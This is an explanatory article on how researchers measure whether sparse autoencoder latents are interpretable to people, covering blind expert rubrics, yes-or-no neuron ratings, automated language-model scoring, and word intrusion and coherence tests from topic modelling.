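# Measuring how interpretable sparse dictionary latents are to people

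## What dictionary latents are and what a rater sees

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can understand. Each part is called a latent (many papers say "feature"), and the latents of one autoencoder together make up its dictionary. Dictionaries range from a few hundred latents to millions. Papers routinely describe latents as interpretable, such as one that detects Arabic script or one that detects DNA sequences. Calling a latent interpretable is partly a claim about people, since it implies that a person who studied the latent would understand what it responds to. Researchers have tested this claim by having people rate latents blind, by asking them to find an example that does not belong with the others, and by using language models in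 place of people.

### Activations, neurons and polysemanticity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer outputs a list of numbers called activations. A neuron is one position in that list, so it has one activation on every token. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) describe an ideal case in which each neuron encodes exactly one concept, and anyone can identify that concept by looking at the inputs that activate the neuron.

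Many neurons in neural networks are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model of their own, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees that this neuron is active learns very little about what the model is processing.

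The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and gives each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. The directions overlap, but they seldom interfere much because only a few concepts are present in any one stretch of text. A single neuron then contributes to many concepts, which makes it hard to interpret on its own.

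Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which neurons typically fired one at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They showed how this can happen with a small calculation. Suppose a model has a single neuron, either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. This result persuaded the team to stop trying to build networks with monosemantic neurons and to look for more interpretable directions in existing networks.

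### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

"Towards Monosemanticity" studies a deliberately small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. The paper uses autoencoders trained on 8 billion of the model's activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The dictionary it studies most closely, A/1, has 4,096 latents, or eight for every neuron.

In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of latent activations:

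$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

Training sets the weights $\mathbf{W}$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$. The ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

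Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. Apart from the offset, the reconstruction is the sum of the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by λ. The penalty pushes most of the activations to zero.

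Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on an input. Training cannot minimise L0 directly, because a count changes in jumps and has no slope for the optimiser to follow, so it penalises the sum of activations instead. This penalty also shrinks the activations, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate with a single latent whose correct value is 1. With λ = 1 the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = ½, so the latent's activation is half what it should be. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, kept 32. Larger models tend to need more. Burget, in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, quotes Anthropic's figure of fewer than 300 active latents per token for its Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, compared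 with a rule of thumb of 20 to 100.

Sparsity matters because without it many sets of directions would rebuild the activations equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, illustrates this with two axes. If every example uses both axes at once, rotated axes describe the data just as well. If each example uses only one axis, almost any rotation makes the description less sparse, so the original pair can be identified from the data. That is a reason to hope that a sparse dictionary will contain meaningful directions, but it does not guarantee this.

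### The page a rater works from

A person who judges a latent works from a page of text snippets and numbers. Bricken and colleagues designed a layout for this page that later tools have copied. One of the latents they examined in detail, A/1/2357, is a good example for explaining the layout.

The most prominent items are the top-activating examples, the snippets on which the latent fires most strongly. Each shows one selected token with four tokens of context on either side, and a coloured background marks the tokens on which the latent is active. For A/1/2357, the marked text looks like gibberish but is base64, an encoding that writes binary data, such as an image attached to an email, with 64 characters: the upper- and lower-case letters, the digits, + and /. A programmer will recognise it quickly, but someone who has never met base64 may see only noise, so how interpretable a latent seems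 depends a good deal on whom a study recruits.

The rater also sees snippets on which the latent fires more weakly. For their blind rating, the team divided the range between zero and each latent's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Snippets with weak activations often fit the latent's apparent meaning less well. For example, one latent in the same dictionary responds to Arabic script. Where its activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic, but where it is barely active, only 25% are. The snippets come with a histogram of activation strengths, so the rater can judge how much of the latent's activity the strongest examples represent.

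The rater also sees the output tokens that the latent promotes. In a one-layer model, researchers can calculate from the weights roughly how much an active latent raises or lowers the score, called a logit, of every possible next token. A/1/2357 raises the scores of typical base64 fragments; the three base64 latents in the dictionary promote tokens such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp". The promoted tokens are a useful cross-check because the autoencoder's training used only activations, with no information about the model's output. Underlines in the snippets show the results of a more direct test. The team set the latent to zero, reran the rest of the model, and used blue underlines for tokens that became less likely and red underlines for those that became more likely.

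The obvious label for A/1/2357, "base64", is only approximately right. The latent fires mainly on letters in base64 strings and skips isolated digits, which have their own latent, A/1/2364. This separation comes from how the model splits text into tokens. Two neighbouring digits would have formed a single token, so a lone digit implies that the next token will not be a digit, and a separate latent can use that information. The third base64 latent, A/1/1544, looked arbitrary until the team noticed that it prefers base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. In a smaller dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent covers all of these cases. Anyone designing a measure of interpretability has to decide how much credit a rater should get for labelling A/1/2357 "base64".

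The team also ran checks that go beyond what a rater sees. They built a formula that scores how much more probable a string is as random base64 than as ordinary text, and compared it with the latent's activity. The correlation was only 0.38, against 0.74 for the Arabic latent and its own formula. They attributed most of the shortfall to the formula, which also reacts to hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a separate latent. This is plausible, but it means they trusted the human reading over a numerical check that disagreed with it, in a case they had picked for being easy to check. Two other comparisons favour the latent more clearly. The neuron most correlated with it has a correlation of just 0.18 and also fires on code, HTML labels and parts of URLs. A dictionary for a second model, which started from a different random initialization, contains a very similar latent, with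 a correlation of 0.85.

The page has since become a standard format. The *sae-vis announcement post* introduced an open-source library for making pages in Anthropic's style, and *SAEDashboard* extends that library to make them in bulk. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed their raters pages from an open-source visualizer of this kind and hid which autoencoder and layer each latent came from. The raters answered yes, no or maybe to whether some explanation fitted the latent, especially its strongest examples.

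Neuronpedia, a public website, lets anyone do the same. Its guide, *SAE Features*, lists the parts of a latent's page: statistics, promoted and suppressed tokens, correlated neurons, top activations, often an explanation by a language model, and a box where visitors can try the latent on their own text. Visitors can also search over 50 million latents and other vectors. One latent strongly promotes variants of the word "dashboard", with scores of up to 2.17, while the tokens it suppresses most are a miscellaneous set, including "wine" and "bite", with weak scores. It is active on only 0.003% of tokens, which makes sampling difficult. A later parallel to A/1/2357 is a latent in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for which Neuronpedia displays the machine-written explanation "references to base64 encoding". This wording leaves it unclear whether the latent fires on base64 strings or on text that discusses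 them.

### Why interpretability needs its own measure

The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and small total activation, and an autoencoder could do well on both with latents that nobody can make sense of. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that several different sparse decompositions can reach a similar loss, so a low loss does not establish that the latents match real concepts, even allowing for differences in order and scale. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) points to known faults of large dictionaries. Latents split into ever narrower ones, as the base64 latent did, and in "absorption" a specific latent takes over cases that a more general one should cover.

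No one has found an easy substitute either. Bricken and colleagues first tried to rate dictionaries by the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and its data, but this measure did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed to them. They relied instead on several signals, the first of which was whether the latents made sense on inspection. *SAEBench* (2025), now the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders, treats the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for judging them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues complained in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) that evaluation in computer vision still rests largely on proxy measures or informal inspection.

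Researchers disagree about how to judge whether a latent is interpretable, and four views recur in the literature. Bricken and colleagues trusted no metric more than human judgment. They considered a blind rating by an expert the best measure and wrote a scoring rubric for it. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp its meaning, and so tell examples that activate it from examples that don't, even if the meaning can't be put into words. Others require a written explanation good enough to predict when the latent will activate. Language models can run this test cheaply, and EleutherAI, a research group, put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300. Sceptics consider an impression of meaning weak evidence, because people readily find a theme in a few strongly activating examples even when the latent also responds to unrelated things.

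Any of these measures should be both reliable and valid. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, for instance if two raters give the same latent the same score. It is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, two raters who see only the ten strongest examples of a latent may agree perfectly that it detects base64, and both be wrong about most of what it does.

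Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, applied the distinction to automated scores, noting that an arbitrary function of the latents could be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. One score in *SAEBench* is computed by removing latents to see whether the damage stays confined to a single concept. At one common setting, this score varied by about 3% between repeated runs, but it fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. The suite's interpretability score, for which one language model writes explanations and another predicts activations from them, varied even less, averaging 0.839 over five runs on the same autoencoder with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin could not check its validity as he had for other scores, because that test relied on artificial data with known contents, which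 contain no text for a language model to explain.

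## The view that blind expert rating is the best measure

If calling a latent interpretable is partly a claim about people, the most direct test is to show the latent to a person. That person should know enough to recognise a pattern such as base64, but should not know whether they are rating a latent or an ordinary neuron. Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgment above other metrics, and in 2023 they used a blind rating of this kind to argue that the typical latent is interpretable.

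There are good reasons to prefer expert rating. Some latents, such as the one for base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, look meaningless until someone finds the right hypothesis. An expert can think of new hypotheses and so may recognize such latents, which is impossible with a fixed formula. Formulas also work for only a few latents. Arabic script is easy to capture in a formula because it has its own blocks of character codes, but text about fantasy games is hard to capture. An expert can also compare the snippets with the promoted tokens and lower the rating if they suggest different meanings.

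### Quick ratings of neurons

The method grew out of an earlier Anthropic study. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to build language models whose neurons would be easier to interpret. They replaced the usual activation function, the step that turns a neuron's input into its output, with one they named SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} \odot \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{x})$$

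SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax value, which is the neuron's share of a fixed total. Nearly all of that total goes to the largest inputs. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and (4, 0, 0, 0) barely changes, but a concept spread evenly over four neurons, as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Training should therefore favour giving a concept its own neuron.

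To find out whether this had worked, Elhage and colleagues needed to know whether a neuron's activations reliably match some property of the input that a person can put into words. Answering that thoroughly takes a long time. Cammarata and colleagues had written two papers on a handful of curve-detecting neurons in image networks. Elhage and colleagues instead checked only whether a person could find a plausible interpretation of a neuron after a short look.

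For each neuron, raters typically saw 20 snippets, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens that strongly activated the neuron. Shades of red showed the strength of each activation. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations, and not interpretable otherwise. The instructions gave two examples of acceptable rules, the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music.

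The team compared models of five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers. At each size, raters judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from a standard one, in random order and without knowing which was which. They also judged 60 neurons from a control model, for a total of 660. In models of up to 40 layers, the raters found about 35% of standard neurons interpretable, compared with about 60% of SoLU neurons. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, that last difference is about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance.

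"Softmax Linear Units" suggested that neurons in the largest model might represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater would not recognise in two minutes. If so, a quick rating partly measures how long the rater is willing to look. It also depends on how strict the rater is. The three raters had all co-written the paper. One accepted only about 20% of standard neurons and the other two about 40%, although all three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons. When they discussed this afterwards, the stricter rater seemed less willing to ignore weak activations.

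Weak activations were the main problem with the study. SoLU on its own made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller, so the team added a normalisation step after it to rescale the layer's output, which restored the lost performance. This step can also enlarge the small activations that SoLU has suppressed. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Among the weaker activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the rescaling than before it. The check was informal and not blind, but later writers have accepted the general picture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, states that SoLU leaves many weakly active neurons polysemantic and that normalisation can bring their mixed signals back.

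The raters had little chance of noticing this, because they saw snippets chosen for their strongest activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the metric. They had hoped that a neuron with a single meaning when strongly active would usually have a single meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for models designed to make strong activations look clean.

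### Rating the whole range of activation

Bricken and colleagues designed their own study to avoid this weakness. Two coauthors, Nick Turner and Adam Jermyn, wrote a scoring rubric, and Jermyn then rated a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He formed one hypothesis about each unit and used it to score the 11 equal activation intervals described earlier, so weak activations counted as well as strong ones.

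The work was slow, and the sample is small. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 units, an average of about 2.5 of the 11 possible intervals per unit. The analysis left out 460 of the dictionary's 4,096 latents, which were either never active in a large sample of text or active less than once in a million examples. The team had the impression that almost none of these were interpretable, so the results exclude some of the dictionary's worst latents.

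The table shows the rubric's six steps applied to the strongest interval of A/1/2357, the base64 latent described earlier, with marks a reasonable rater could give.

| Step | Marks available | Possible marks for A/1/2357 |
|---|---|---|
| Form an interpretation from the promoted tokens and from activations in all intervals | None | "Base64 strings" |
| Rate confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 | 3: a programmer would recognise the pattern |
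| Rate how well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 | 5: the highlighted tokens belong to base64 strings |
| Rate how well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 | 2: the top tokens are typical base64 fragments, but others also occur in ordinary text |
| If some promoted tokens do not fit, check whether a gap in strength separates them from those that do | 0–1 | 1: tokens specific to base64 form a group of their own at the top |
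| Rate how specific the interpretation is | 0–3 | 3: base64 is a narrow category |
| **Total** | **Maximum 14** | **14** |

The available marks add up to 15, but a unit can score at most 14, because a unit with full marks for its promoted tokens has no misfits to separate and scores zero on the next step. A unit with imperfect promoted tokens can also reach 14, as A/1/2357 does here, if it loses one mark for the misfits and gains one for the gap. This leniency is reasonable if the weakly promoted tokens are mostly interference between overlapping directions, which is how the authors interpreted them.

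A/1/2357 gets full credit for the label "base64" even though it doesn't fire on isolated digits. The rubric has the rater check whether the tokens that activate a latent fit the interpretation, but not whether the latent fires everywhere it should. Bricken and colleagues cared more about the first check, because firing on unrelated things is a sign that a unit is polysemantic. For someone who wants to use a latent as a detector, the cases it misses matter just as much, and a score of 14 doesn't show how common they are.

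### What the ratings showed

The median latent interval scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0. The authors considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8, a threshold they described as very subjective. They took the 12 to mean that the rater had a confident, specific and consistent hypothesis that also explained the promoted tokens. The 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

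A median of 0 is consistent with a third of neurons having a clear meaning and the rest having none, as the SoLU ratings of standard models would suggest. The two studies are therefore compatible on this point, although they used different models and standards.

Examples from stronger activation intervals fitted the hypotheses better than examples from weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues thought this might mean that the latents were not quite right. If a latent's direction differs slightly from the one that best represents a concept, the mismatch would show up mainly when the latent is weakly active. They also conceded that some polysemanticity might be hidden in low activations. Their ratings are better evidence about strong and moderate activations than about the weakest ones, though they cover far more of the activation range than the SoLU study did.

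The team also used the rubric on a dictionary trained on a scrambled version of their language model. They shuffled the numbers inside each weight matrix, which destroys what the model has learned, and then trained an autoencoder on its activations. Many of the latents fire on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others fire on arbitrary-looking parts of broad categories such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for these.

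Human and automated ratings differed on the scrambled model. When Anthropic's Claude both wrote the explanations and predicted activations from them, the scrambled model's latents had a higher median score than the real ones, because a latent that fires on one word is easy to explain and predict. Jermyn rated the real latents higher. This difference is probably the best evidence in the paper for trusting an expert over an automated score.

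However, this result is partly due to the rubric. According to the paper, the scrambled model's more interpretable latents scored lower because they got zero for their promoted tokens, which random weights make meaningless. A human who judged activations alone might well have made the same mistake as the automated score. Even under the full rubric, a latent in a model that has learned nothing could earn 3 marks for confidence, 5 for activations and 3 for specificity if it fires on exactly one word. Its total of 11 would be one below the median for real latents. A high score shows that a person can understand when a latent fires, but it is much weaker evidence that the latent reflects something the model learned.

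### How well the design supports the result

The most obvious weakness is that there was only one rater. Jermyn was an author of the paper, had helped write the rubric, and also worked on the analysis of how latents split in larger dictionaries. His experience probably helped him recognise unusual patterns, but it also means the scores measure how well one of the best-prepared people in the world could interpret the latents. Because nobody else scored the same units, we can't tell how far another expert would have agreed.

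The blinding was also imperfect, because latents are active on far fewer tokens than neurons and a rater can see this on the page. In the random text that the team used for automated scoring, 88% of the average latent's activations were zero, compared with 54% for the average neuron. A page with colour on nearly half of the tokens is therefore likely to show a neuron. A rater who guesses this may give up sooner, and a unit scores 0 if the rater has no hypothesis for it. This was less of a problem for the SoLU raters, since every page they saw showed a neuron.

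Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0 and 12, because Claude, which had no stake in the outcome, also predicted latents' activations better than neurons'. But the size of the gap is less trustworthy than its direction. Bricken and colleagues could have tested the blinding by asking Jermyn to guess whether each unit was a latent or a neuron and checking how often he was right.

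The figure of 412 scores also overstates how much independent evidence there is. Intervals from the same unit share a hypothesis, so if the hypothesis is wrong, several scores are likely to be wrong together. A standard formula gives the effective sample size when ratings come in groups:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of scores, *m* the average number per unit and *ρ* the correlation between scores from the same unit. With about 2.5 scores per unit and a correlation of 0.5, the study's 412 scores are equivalent to about 230 independent scores. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to only 162, one for each unit. The smaller effective sample matters little for a difference as large as the one between latents and neurons, but it would matter a great deal to anyone using the rubric to compare two dictionaries with similar scores.

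Adding the marks together causes a more serious problem. Confidence, promoted tokens and specificity are largely properties of the whole latent, so a rater may give much the same marks for them in every interval. A latent with full marks on those steps starts with 9 points, already above the authors' threshold of 8, before the rater considers whether the interval's tokens fit. For example, most of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is barely active are not Arabic, so a strict rater might give its weakest interval 1 mark out of 5 for fit. The interval would still score 10 and count as quite interpretable.

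The median of 12 is ambiguous for the same reason. It could come from intervals whose tokens all fit a slightly vague hypothesis, or from intervals that scored only 3 out of 5 for fit but had full marks for everything else. These are very different results for anyone who wants to know what it means when a latent is active. Separate medians for each step would be more informative than the total.

Equal intervals have a drawback too, because sampling equally from them can underrepresent weak activations. Suppose a latent is active on 10,000 tokens, and 9,000 of these activations fall in the weakest of the 11 intervals. A sample drawn equally from all intervals would take only one eleventh of its examples from that group, while a sample drawn by deciles, which hold equal numbers of activations, would take nine tenths. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of Anthropic's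 later work on larger models, objected to evenly spaced intervals in the company's displays and proposed labeling each interval with its share of all activations, so that readers could see whether an interval that fits badly holds 0.4% of the activations or most of them.

Bricken and colleagues gave strong activations so much weight because, in a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so strong activations affect the model's predictions most. When activations are weighted by strength, most of the Arabic latent's activity does come from Arabic text. This is a good argument for using equal intervals to understand how a latent influences the model. Deciles are better for someone who sees a latent fire on new text and wants to know what that probably means.

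The paper lists some caveats about its human and automated experiments. After looking through many latents, the authors believed these caveats did not affect the results. They encouraged readers to check by browsing the dictionary in random order or sorting it by measures of importance such as maximum activation. Publishing every latent was a safeguard, since anyone can look for counterexamples. But readers who browse the public pages know which units are latents, so their checks cannot replace a second blind rating.

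### Rubric scores and yes-or-no ratings

The SoLU raters had two options, and the raters in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' study of gated autoencoders could also answer "maybe". In both studies, a unit counts as interpretable if some explanation fits its activations, mainly the strongest ones. The rubric is stricter. It also takes weaker activations into account, and a unit gets a high score if the rater has a confident and narrow hypothesis that also explains the unit's effect on the output.

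Raters can judge the same unit differently under the two approaches. A neuron that fires on any phrase relating to music clearly counts as interpretable under the SoLU instructions, but would probably score lower for specificity under the rubric. People may understand this neuron just as well as one that fires only on opera reviews. Rewarding specificity also tends to favour larger dictionaries, since their latents are usually narrower. It is reasonable to want narrow latents, but narrowness is separate from whether people can understand them.

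Promoted tokens are also a less useful criterion outside the small model the team wrote the rubric for. In a deeper model, an early latent may act mostly through later layers, so its promoted tokens can look random even if its role is clear. Such a latent could lose 3 marks because it is early in the network. A plain yes-or-no rating would avoid this penalty.

Yes-or-no ratings are also quicker, and their results are easier to explain. Most readers can understand "raters found 60% of these neurons interpretable", while "the median was 12" needs a longer explanation. However, yes-or-no results depend on a single threshold. A rater who requires 90% of activations to fit will report a lower share of interpretable units than one who requires 80%, and the result doesn't show how far each unit was from passing. A middle answer such as "maybe" helps a little, but raters may use it for different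 reasons, such as doubt about their own explanation or a pattern with many exceptions.

Neither approach can cover a whole dictionary. At one or two minutes per neuron, one pass through the 660 neurons in the SoLU study takes 11 to 22 hours. Rating all 11 intervals for each of the 4,096 latents in A/1 would require about 45,000 scores, more than a hundred times as many as Jermyn gave, and newer dictionaries hold millions of latents. EleutherAI called this an intractable problem of scale for human labellers.

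Some researchers have responded by simplifying the scale and having a language model do the rating. *Llama Scope* (2024), which introduced a large set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, used a single scale from 1 to 5 for how consistently a latent's activations follow a pattern. A score of 5 means a clear pattern with no exceptions, 3 means a clear overall pattern with quite a few exceptions, and 1 means no discernible pattern. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used the same scale, but also asked the model for a brief explanation.

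This scale is close to the rubric's step for activations and avoids adding up different qualities, but it still raises the question of how to score broad latents. A latent with a "broad consistent theme but lacking structure" scores only 2, below one with a clear pattern and many exceptions. So a latent that responds to everything about music could score lower than one that usually responds to opera reviews but often fires on something else.

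## Word intrusion tests and coherence scores for topics and word vectors

In the studies described so far, raters judged for themselves how clear a pattern was, so their scores depended on how strict they were. Topic model researchers faced the same problem in the 2000s and devised a test with a right answer.

A topic model is a statistical method for finding groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur together in a collection of documents. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and the model represents each document as a mixture of topics, such as 70% politics and 30% transport.

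People usually read a topic as a short list of its most probable words. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) includes a topic with the top words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting", which most readers would call art. Before this paper, researchers typically printed a few such lists and compared models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a trained model gives to documents it has not seen. Held-out likelihood has the same weakness as a sparse autoencoder's training loss, since a model can fit the data well with topics that nobody understands.

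### The word intrusion task

Chang and colleagues took the five most probable words of a topic, added one word that did not belong, shuffled the six and asked people to find the odd one out. Nearly everyone picks "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". People can only guess when shown "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", with a one in six chance of being right.

Chang and colleagues drew the intruder at random from words with a low probability in the topic, so that it would be unlikely to fit by accident. They also required it to have a high probability in some other topic, because otherwise people could have spotted it just because it was rare.

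The score for a topic is called model precision, and it is the share of people who find the intruder:

$$\mathrm{MP}_k^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbb{1}\left(i_{k,s}^m = \omega_k^m\right)$$

Here $\omega_k^m$ is the intruder that the researchers added to topic *k* of model *m*, $i_{k,s}^m$ is the word that person *s* picked, and *S* is the number of people. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two words match and 0 otherwise.

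Another topic from the *New York Times* articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people who saw it picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. At most one person found the real intruder, so the model precision is at most 1/8, or 0.125. That is below the one in six expected from guessing, but these people clearly weren't guessing. They saw a political topic with a stray word in it. A low precision can therefore mean either that a topic is a jumble or that it is a good topic with one bad word.

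The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Eight workers did each job, which had ten tasks and paid 7 to 15 cents. Eight raters give only a rough estimate for a single topic, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points if 75% of all people would find the topic's intruder. The team removed proper names from the articles because in early trials people needed too much encyclopedic knowledge to do well.

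The study fitted three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to two collections: 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to appear together, had the best held-out likelihood in most cases. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave unseen words about 4% more probability than latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard model of the time. But people generally found the intruders in its topics least often. Across the nine models for each collection, precision tended to fall as likelihood rose.

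Nine models are too few to establish that better prediction causes worse topics. Chang and colleagues suggested that the correlated model may have done poorly partly because its questions were harder. When topics are correlated, the intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one shown, which makes it harder to spot. Still, the study did not support the assumption that a model with a better fit has topics that make more sense to people.

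### Coherence scores

Paying people to judge every new model is slow, so researchers looked for a formula that would give similar results. Most of the formulas rest on the idea that the words of a good topic turn up near each other in ordinary text. The usual choice is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which for two words is:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

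$P(w_i)$ is the share of short stretches of text, often ten words long, that contain the word $w_i$, and $P(w_i, w_j)$ is the share that contain both $w_i$ and $w_j$. Researchers estimate these shares from a large reference corpus such as Wikipedia.

As an invented example, suppose a million stretches of text include 1,000 with "museum", 2,000 with "painting" and 100 with both. If the words were unrelated, about two stretches would contain both, so the pair occurs 50 times more often than chance predicts. NPMI divides the log of that ratio, ln 50 ≈ 3.91, by the negative log of the pair's probability, −ln 0.0001 ≈ 9.21, which gives 0.42. Unrelated words score 0, words that never occur together score −1, and words that occur only together score 1. A topic's score is the sum or average over all pairs of its top words (45 pairs for ten words).

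The denominator corrects a bias towards rare words. For two words that occur only together, the numerator equals −ln of their frequency, which is 4.6 if they appear in 1% of stretches of text and 9.2 if they appear in 0.01%, although the association is perfect in both cases. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, found this bias in real topics. People gave the top rating to both "album, band, music, release, song" and "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor". On a scale from 0 to 1, the music topic scored 0.37 and the biology topic 0.61 without the correction, compared with 0.56 and 0.59 with it.

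Lau and colleagues reused the topics and intrusion results of the 2009 study and asked people to rate each topic's coherence on a three-point scale. When they averaged the scores of all the topics in a model, NPMI correlated with the ratings at 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.98 for the news articles, using a reference corpus from the same source, but each figure is based on only nine models. For individual topics, about 900 per collection, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.74.

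Even the lower figures matched or exceeded the agreement between one rater and the average of the others, which was 0.62 to 0.63. That is a modest standard, since a single crowd worker's rating out of three is noisy. For the intrusion task, Lau and colleagues trained a program to find the intruder from word co-occurrence. Its results on individual topics correlated with people's at 0.55 to 0.65, compared with about 0.75 between two random halves of the human raters.

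The two human tasks also gave conflicting results for some topics. Their scores correlated at 0.90 or more when averaged over whole models, but only at about 0.65 for single topics. Raters who saw "business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder" without the added intruder gave it 0.94 out of 1 for coherence, but it scored 0.25 in the intrusion task because people picked "loch". In contrast, "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist" had a coherence of 0.14 and a perfect intrusion score. A high intrusion score doesn't guarantee that people could say what a topic is about, because an intruder can be easy to find when it differs sharply from the other words, even if those words have nothing in common.

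### The dispute over automatic scores

After 2014, most developers of topic models stopped testing them on people. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, surveyed forty newer topic models built on neural networks, whose developers all claimed better coherence than earlier work. None of the papers included a systematic human evaluation. Only 28% of those that computed coherence clearly identified the reference corpus, although the score depends on it. The evidence that coherence scores match human judgment came from older models, whose topics are often quite different from those of neural models.

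Hoyle and colleagues retested the scores with one classical model, an implementation of LDA, and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM. They prepared the text the same way for all three, tried 164 settings for each and kept the version with the highest NPMI. Each model produced 50 topics from Wikipedia and 50 from the *New York Times*, 300 in total. The team calculated that it needed at least 15 crowd workers per topic to detect differences between models reliably, and concluded that the earlier studies, which used eight, were too small.

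D-VAE scored clearly highest by NPMI, with LDA second. People's judgments were mixed, with D-VAE doing better on intrusion and LDA on ratings. These differences were small, as precision ranged from about 0.7 to 0.8 and average ratings from 2.5 to 2.8 out of 3. For individual topics, NPMI correlated with intrusion results at 0.27 to 0.43 and with ratings at 0.34 to 0.48, depending on the collection and which full reference corpus the team used.

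To see how this affects someone choosing between models, the team drew two random sets of 50 topics from the pool for a collection and treated them as the output of two models. They tested whether the sets differed significantly on the automatic score and on the human scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. Between 31% and 48% of the differences that were significant by NPMI were not significant in the human scores. For the best version of any automatic score, the figure was about a fifth.

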